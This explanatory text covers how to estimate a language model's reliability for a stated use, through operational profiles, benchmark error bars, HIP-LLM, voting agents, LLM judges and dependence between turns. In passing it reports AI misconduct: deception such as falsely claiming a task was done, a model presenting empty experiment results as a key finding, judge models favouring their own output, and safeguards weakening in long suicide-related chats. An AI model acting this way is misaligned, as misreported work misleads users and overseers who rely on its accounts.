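### Failures on real traffic and in unusual use

OpenAI has published some failure rates for samples that resemble real traffic. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported deception in 2.1% of the model's responses after reasoning, compared with 4.8% for the earlier model o3. Falsely claiming to have completed a task, for example, counted as deception. These rates are closer to Musa's failure intensity than benchmark scores are, but they cover only one kind of failure and average over all users. A person who often gives the model impossible tasks could see a much higher rate.

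Averages can also hide failures in rare kinds of use. Later the same month, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, after many messages over a long period, give an answer that went against its safeguards.

The statement gave no indication of how often this happened. Tests that follow the usual mix of conversations would reveal little about the frequency, because few of those conversations would be long. For example, if a test included six long conversations and none of them failed, the probability of failure in a long conversation could still be as high as 39% (at 95% confidence).

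### Two models that tie on one set of tasks

The mix of tasks can affect which of two models looks better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable's score as 174. But Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65% when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them on tasks from Epoch's own work.

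Epoch had published a first round of these tests in October, with earlier models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning. Each model received its own workspace and roughly the information a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task without human help. Staff then checked the work against a list of requirements. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead with 65%.

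Task mix alone could produce a gap like the one in November. Suppose the two models are equally good at clearly defined tasks, but Fable is 34 points better at open-ended ones. They would tie on a benchmark of only clearly defined tasks, but Fable would lead by 17 points on an even mix. Benchmarks do lean toward clearly defined tasks. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined three that aim to represent paid digital work and found their tasks well defined and relatively self-contained.

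In October, all the leading models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. This doesn't show that Fable 5.2's advantage comes from open-ended work, since such work could be equally hard for both models.

There is firmer evidence that models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares the earlier versions of the two models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering, while Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. A software company might reasonably prefer Fable despite its lower overall score.

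A different set of tasks reverses Epoch's November result. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks, despite the model's weakness in software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design, finance and law, because they expect frontier models to be most valuable there. Like Tian's weighting of customers by commercial importance, this choice reflects a judgment about which uses matter most. The ranking applies to a particular company only if its work resembles the benchmark's mix of tasks.

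Grading may explain as much of the gap as task mix does. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the requirements on Epoch's list. Hong and colleagues stress that such work still fails, because a manager would reject it or send it back. In November, none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. With an oracle that accepts only finished work, both models would therefore have failed every time, and there would have been no 17-point gap.

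Partial credit is still informative, since work that meets most requirements may take less time to repair. But the value of partial credit depends on which requirements the work meets. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment in which it set the output limit for other models too low for them to finish their answers, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these empty results as a key finding about the models' abilities. A single mistake like this can make a report useless even if it meets most other requirements.

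Epoch's staff graded the work by hand, which avoided the risk that a model acting as the oracle would favour its own output. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. But human graders have their own tastes, and another company's staff might have written a different list of requirements.

Chance could also account for part of the difference. If the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, an average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point lead would then be unlikely to arise by chance alone, but the true lead could be from a few points to over 30.

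The overall scores do not show how much of the gap comes from grading and how much from task mix. To find out, Epoch would need to grade both models' work on ordinary benchmark tasks with the same kind of list it uses for its own tasks. Grading would be the more likely explanation if the gap remained, and task mix if it disappeared.

### Reusing a model with a long record

The proven-in-use rules for safety software would require much more specific evidence than a language model's popularity, though a company that builds a product on a popular model may feel that millions of users have already tested it. Few such products perform safety functions, so the rules rarely apply to them, but the rules are a useful standard for judging how strong the earlier use is as evidence.

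Zhao's example is an assistant that reads a customer's account summary and the company's policies, answers questions about bills and recommends when to involve staff. It cannot change anything in the account.

| Proven-in-use condition | What the company has |
|---|---|
| A clearly limited function | The assistant has one, but the underlying model does not |
| Evidence about a specific configuration | Its instructions and documents are new, and the supplier may update the model |
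| Sufficiently similar earlier use | Broad topic shares for the general public |
| Detection and reporting of failures | Feedback from some users, mostly visible only to the supplier |
| Enough use without failure | An enormous volume of use, with many known failures |

Volume is the easiest condition to satisfy. The lenient end of level 4 requires 46,000 demands without a failure, and ChatGPT's users, at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, send that many in less than two seconds. But ChatGPT failed on some of those messages, and hardly any of them were about this company's bills.

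Similarity of use is much harder to demonstrate. The published categories are too broad to single out billing disputes, and the company cannot read other people's conversations to see which ones resemble its own. Like Ariane 5's guidance unit, the product has a long record that may be a poor guide to how it handles new inputs. Unlike Ariane's engineers, the company has no description of the old inputs to compare with the new ones.

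The record of failures is also incomplete. Zhao cites work by Zhou and colleagues, who compared several families of language models. The models trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but they also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. People in the study overlooked some of these errors, especially on difficult questions.

Even a perfect record would apply only to one configuration, which in Zhao's account includes the model's parameters, its standing instructions, the documents it retrieves, its filters and the way the service routes requests. A supplier can change several of these without the company's involvement. Zhao also cites Lingjiao Chen and colleagues, who found that versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved substantially differently.

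The company can collect more relevant evidence itself. About 300 independent billing conversations without a failure, drawn from its own customers' requests, would show at 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100 fail. This sample is tiny compared with the model's earlier use, but it reflects the company's own operational profile and configuration. If the supplier replaces the model the following month, the company will have to repeat the test or justify relying on the old results.

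## Estimating a language model's reliability for a stated use, 2025 and 2026

A company that knows roughly what its customers ask a language model to do still needs to know how often the model fails on each kind of request. Most published failure rates come from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Researchers have recently begun to treat benchmark scores as statistical evidence, and some have combined them with an operational profile.

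### Error bars on benchmark scores

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger population of questions. A model that answers 80% of 1,000 independent questions correctly then has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. But questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller therefore recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this. If each group has m questions and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, n questions are worth only about

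n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 questions are worth 333, and the standard error rises to 2.2 points.

HiBayES, a method that Luettgau and colleagues published in 2025, also groups related benchmarks, so that results on one inform the estimate for another. Both methods assume that the benchmark's mix of questions represents use, and include no explicit operational profile. An error bar shows how much a score might change with other questions of the same kinds, but not how often the model would fail for people who ask different kinds.

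### Adding a profile

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues add the operational profile to the reliability estimate in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. Their method, HIP-LLM, defines reliability as the probability that a model completes the next N tasks without failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from a stated profile. If the model succeeds on a task with probability s, its reliability is sᴺ. A task can include several prompts, but the model must start each task with no memory of earlier ones.

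HIP-LLM divides use into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains. If domain i has share Wᵢ of all tasks, and subdomain j has share Ωᵢⱼ of that domain's tasks and success probability sᵢⱼ, then

s = Σᵢ Wᵢ Σⱼ Ωᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ.

As in Musa's method, multiplying the shares at each level gives the share of a narrow class. The researchers tested four models, all old by the standards of late 2026, on four benchmarks: MBPP (basic Python problems), DS-1000 (data science problems), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages) and RACE-H (a multiple-choice reading test at high-school level).

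| Share of tasks correct | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 0.471 | 0.440 | 0.450 | 0.447 |
| DS-1000 | 0.420 | 0.490 | 0.493 | 0.483 |
| BoolQ | 0.909 | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.883 |
| RACE-H | 0.552 | 0.820 | 0.840 | 0.859 |

The effect of the profile is clearest for someone who uses a model only for tasks like those in BoolQ and RACE-H. If a fraction w of the tasks are like those in RACE-H, GPT-4o's success rate is 0.909(1 − w) + 0.552w. In the middle row of the next table, w is RACE-H's share of the two benchmarks' combined size.

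| RACE-H's share of use | GPT-4o: next task / next ten | Claude Sonnet 4.5: next task / next ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% / 26% | 89.4% / 33% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% / 4% | 86.9% / 25% |
| 90% | 58.8% / 0.5% | 84.6% / 19% |

GPT-4o's success rate falls by 29 points between the first and last rows, while Sonnet's falls by 5. As in the error formula for profiles, GPT-4o's rate falls more because its scores on the two benchmarks are further apart, by 36 points compared with 6 for Sonnet.

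On these scores, GPT-4o is the better choice only if RACE-H tasks make up less than about 3% of use. Even then, its advantage may be due to chance, because it leads by only 0.9 points on BoolQ. With 3,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. Both models answered the same questions, so a paired comparison, which Miller recommends, would probably be more precise.

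Parts of the HIP-LLM paper are inconsistent with its table of scores. Its discussion ranks GPT-4o second on RACE-H, although the table puts it last by 27 points. It also gives all four models at least an 80% chance of completing the next task, but the table's scores, combined using the paper's weights, give GPT-4o a 68% chance.

The profiles were also invented. The researchers say they took some shares from the sizes of the benchmarks and chose others to see what would happen. Their result shows that a model's success rate can depend heavily on the mix of tasks, but it doesn't measure what any group of GPT-4o's users experienced. The effect may also be smaller for newer models. When Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues made the same change in the mix for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026), the model's estimated success rate fell only from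 0.903 to 0.891.

### Ranges from sets of priors

Like the model that Popov applied to vehicles, HIP-LLM updates prior beliefs with test results. Subdomains in the same domain share an expected success rate, μ, and a strength of belief, ν, which acts like a number of imaginary earlier tasks. After C successes in N tasks, the estimate for a subdomain is

(C + μν) / (N + ν).

If μ is 0.9 and ν is 40, eight successes in ten tasks give an estimate of 0.88, while 800 in 1,000 give 0.80. HIP-LLM estimates μ and ν from all the subdomains in a domain, so the estimate for a subdomain with few tests depends more on results from the others. This pooling is reasonable if the subdomains require the same skills. The method treats separate domains, such as coding and law, as unrelated.

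Since people rarely agree on one prior, HIP-LLM repeats the calculation for many priors and reports the range of results. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in ten flips, and the prior adds one to three imaginary heads and one to three imaginary tails. The estimated chance of heads is between 4/14 and 6/14, or 0.29 and 0.43. After 300 heads in 1,000 flips, the range narrows to between 0.300 and 0.302.

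A range of priors can easily include beliefs that the assessor does not hold. For an assessor who expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, the HIP-LLM paper suggests priors with an expected rate of a/(a + b), where a is between 8 and 18 and b is between 2 and 4. But a = 8 and b = 4 give an expected rate of 67%, well below the assessor's range.

The researchers also compared HIP-LLM with simpler methods on simulated data with a known true success rate of 58.6%. With 100 to 1,000 tests per subdomain, the simplest method was wrong by 0.8 points when it used the true profile and 1.3 points when it used the sizes of the data sets. With ten times as many tests, the errors were 0.7 and 0.5 points, a reversal that may be due to chance. Two of HIP-LLM's estimates from the larger set of tests lie outside their own 90% ranges, which is impossible under the paper's definitions. The simulation is therefore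 poor evidence that HIP-LLM is more accurate than a plain weighted average.

### Three agents that vote

Developers sometimes run several models on the same task and take a majority vote. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues used HIP-LLM to estimate how often each model fails, then calculated how often the vote would fail. Let θᵥ be the probability that the voting step itself fails, and Φ the probability that at least two of the three agents fail. The researchers count the whole system as failing with probability

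θᵥ + (1 − θᵥ)Φ.

If the agents fail independently with probabilities a, b and c, then Φ = ab + ac + bc − 2abc. Three agents that each fail on 5% of demands would give Φ = 0.7%. But adding more agents cannot reduce the system's failure probability below θᵥ.

The agents had to read images of a European Chemicals Agency web page about a substance and list its official hazard statements. An answer was correct only if the list matched the agency's exactly. The researchers ran each model ten times on each of nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol. Two substances had one hazard statement and seven had several. The researchers declared a profile in which these groups made up 20% and 80% of use, but they had no data on actual use. A company also could not sort new demands into these groups before processing them, because the number of statements is part of the answer.

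| | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the agents | – | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, from its actual results | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

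Voting did much better than the two weaker agents but did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini, which never failed. When the weaker agents fail together, they can outvote the best one. If they failed independently, this would happen on about 0.101 × 0.429, or 4.3%, of demands with several statements. With the other two agents this weak, voting would help only if the best agent failed on more than about 8% of those demands.

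In fact, the two weaker agents never failed on the same run. The vote failed only once, when Gemini's service was unavailable and Qwen omitted a statement. The two remaining agents disagreed, a case the calculation did not include. The voting step also has to be dependable. If it failed on 5% of demands, the system's estimated failure probability would be 8.3% to 10.8%, hardly better than Gemini alone.

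The ranges in the table are too narrow because they reflect the choice of prior but not sampling error, and they treat repeated runs on a substance as independent. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and Qwen's 30 came from three, so ten runs on a substance revealed little more than one run would. With no failures on seven substances, the failure probability could still be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the ranges became 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8% to 40.7% for the calculated vote. The data therefore cannot show whether voting is better or worse than using the best agent.

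In one experiment in the HIP-LLM paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of MBPP problems on its first attempt and 49.4% within three attempts. If each attempt had an independent 47.1% chance of success, the model would have solved 85% within three attempts. It evidently failed on mostly the same problems each time, so repeating a test is a poor substitute for testing a new demand.

### A claim about billing disputes

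Zhao, who also worked on HIP-LLM, argues that a reliability figure should describe a model as particular users use it. Anyone reporting one therefore has to specify the users, the version of the service, what counts as one demand, which failures matter and how strong the evidence is.

For the billing assistant, Zhao suggests counting a whole conversation about a disputed bill as one demand. A serious failure is materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account information or a false report that the dispute is resolved. The company accepts the assistant only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure.

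In Zhao's hypothetical example, the estimated failure rate is 1.8%, but the upper confidence limit is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the assistant yet. About 12 serious failures in 670 independent conversations would produce these figures. If the observed rate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need about 1,400 conversations in total to bring the limit below 2.5%.

The company also has to decide how to count conversations that the assistant passes to staff. If it always counts them as acceptable, an assistant that passes every customer to staff will meet the target without resolving any disputes.

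### Different wordings of the same request

A profile might list "customer disputes a duplicate charge" as one demand, although customers can express it in thousands of ways. Since such differences can matter as much as Sclar and colleagues found, Zhao proposes describing them with a second set of probabilities inside each demand. If P(d) is the probability of demand d, K(x|d) the probability that a user expresses it as text x, and φ(x) the probability that the model fails on that text, then

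p = Σ P(d) Σ K(x|d) φ(x).

Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of disputes that customers explain in full sentences and 10% of those they describe in a few abbreviated words. If a tenth of customers abbreviate, 1.9% of conversations fail, but if half do, 5.5% fail, even though the disputes are the same.

A sample of real customer messages already includes variation in wording, so testers who use one should not add more. Testers who write their own cases need to know which wordings customers use and how often. Paraphrases generated by another model don't provide those frequencies, and they may change the meaning. For example, "I was charged twice" and "I wasn't charged twice" look much alike but require different answers. If the frequencies are uncertain, testers can report the lowest reliability figure across a plausible range of frequencies.

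### Unreliable judges

Experts can't read every conversation, so companies often use another language model to decide which ones failed. Zhao notes that these judges can favour an answer because of its position or length, or because it came from the same model as the judge. Adding more judges doesn't remove a bias they share.

As with rare topics in the ChatGPT data, even a few false alarms can distort the estimate for rare failures. Suppose 1.8% of conversations contain a serious failure, and the judge detects 80% of these but also flags 1% of good conversations. The measured failure rate will be 2.4%. A company that knows both of the judge's error rates can correct this to 1.8%. But if it wrongly believes that the judge flags 2% of good conversations, its corrected estimate will be 0.5%.

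*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics directly on raw judge scores, which it describes as common practice. Its software, evalstats, offers corrections based on prediction-powered inference. In the simplest form of this method, experts label a random subset of the conversations. The analyst then takes the judge's average score over all conversations and adds the experts' average on the subset minus the judge's average on the subset.

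The correction removes the bias but may not save much work. With the judge above, 10,000 judged conversations and 1,000 expert labels would give a standard error of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.42 points for the expert labels alone. The judge reduces the error so little here because its mistakes are almost as common as the failures it is meant to count.

### Dependence between turns

In a long conversation, one wrong answer can lead to others. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues studied this with a hidden Markov model. Like a Cleanroom usage model, it is a chain of states with fixed transition probabilities, but analysts can't observe the states directly and have to infer them from the pattern of successes and failures. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 the questions from each domain in one continuous conversation.

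For Claude's reasoning tasks, they fitted three states with success rates of about 95%, 66% and 16%. Each state tended to persist, and the worst would last 16 tasks on average. A user could see a long series of failures after a long period of good answers, much as Bishop found with slowly changing reactor inputs.

The estimated success rate was 0.893, with a 95% interval 22 percentage points wide. The interval was much narrower when the researchers assumed the tasks were independent. They conclude that ignoring dependence between tasks can make a reliability claim overconfident.

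Their other results make this conclusion less certain. When they shuffled the outcomes, which should remove any effect of order, the interval was still 23 points wide. On simulated data with independent outcomes, the hidden Markov model gave an interval about 15 points wide, compared with 2.6 for the model that assumed independence. Much of the extra width therefore seems to come from fitting three states, whether or not they exist. The three-state model also predicted the later reasoning results barely better than a one-state model.

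The researchers made their conversations by joining benchmark questions together, so dependence may still be strong in real conversations. They acknowledge that real users change what they ask after seeing an answer. A programmer, for example, may ask for code and then for help repairing it.

Zhao counts a whole conversation as one demand, which avoids dependence between turns. But separate conversations can still fail for the same reason. If the billing assistant retrieves an outdated refund policy, every customer who asks about refunds that day may get the same wrong answer. Zhao recommends recording which conversations shared a customer, an incident or a set of documents, so that analysts can allow for the dependence between them.

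### When a result expires

A reliability figure can become outdated when the service, its users or the judge changes. Zhao recommends recording the version of each, setting a review date and listing the changes that require an earlier review.

The right response depends on what changed. If customers start to dispute different kinds of charges, the company can reweight its old results, provided it tested enough of each kind. If the company replaces the judge, it can regrade the stored conversations. A change to the service itself usually requires new conversations. Zhao suggests light monitoring between full assessments, because a full assessment for every release would be expensive.

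### The case for benchmarks

A company choosing between ten models can't easily collect 1,400 expert-graded conversations for each. Benchmarks let everyone share the work of writing questions and checking answers. Zhao considers them valuable for comparing models, guiding development and checking whether an update has made a model worse.

Some comparisons don't require a profile. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o mini on all four benchmarks in the HIP-LLM study, so on those scores it is better for every mix of the four kinds of task. The profile matters when each model scores higher on at least one benchmark. For example, Sonnet scored higher than Claude Haiku 3.5 on three of the benchmarks but lower on RACE-H.

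Benchmark results can also provide the failure rates for a reliability estimate if the questions resemble what users ask. But many benchmarks are closer to debug testing because they include questions chosen for their difficulty, so their results need reweighting.

### Comparing predictions with later use

The HIP-LLM, hidden Markov and voting studies all used benchmarks or hand-picked tasks, so none compared a predicted failure rate with the failures users later experienced. Zhao acknowledges that the proposed framework as a whole has not been tested this way either. The framework also covers services like the billing assistant rather than agents that act on their own. For an agent, an assessor would have to judge each action as well as the final answer, and answer the objection that agents have no usable profile.

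The billing company could run the missing test itself. With an estimate of 1.8% from 670 conversations, it should expect about 18 serious failures in a random sample of 1,000 later conversations. Allowing for sampling error in both sets, any count from about 5 to 31 would be consistent with the estimate. If experts found 40, the company would know that the profile, the grading or the service differed from what it had assumed, and it could check each one.
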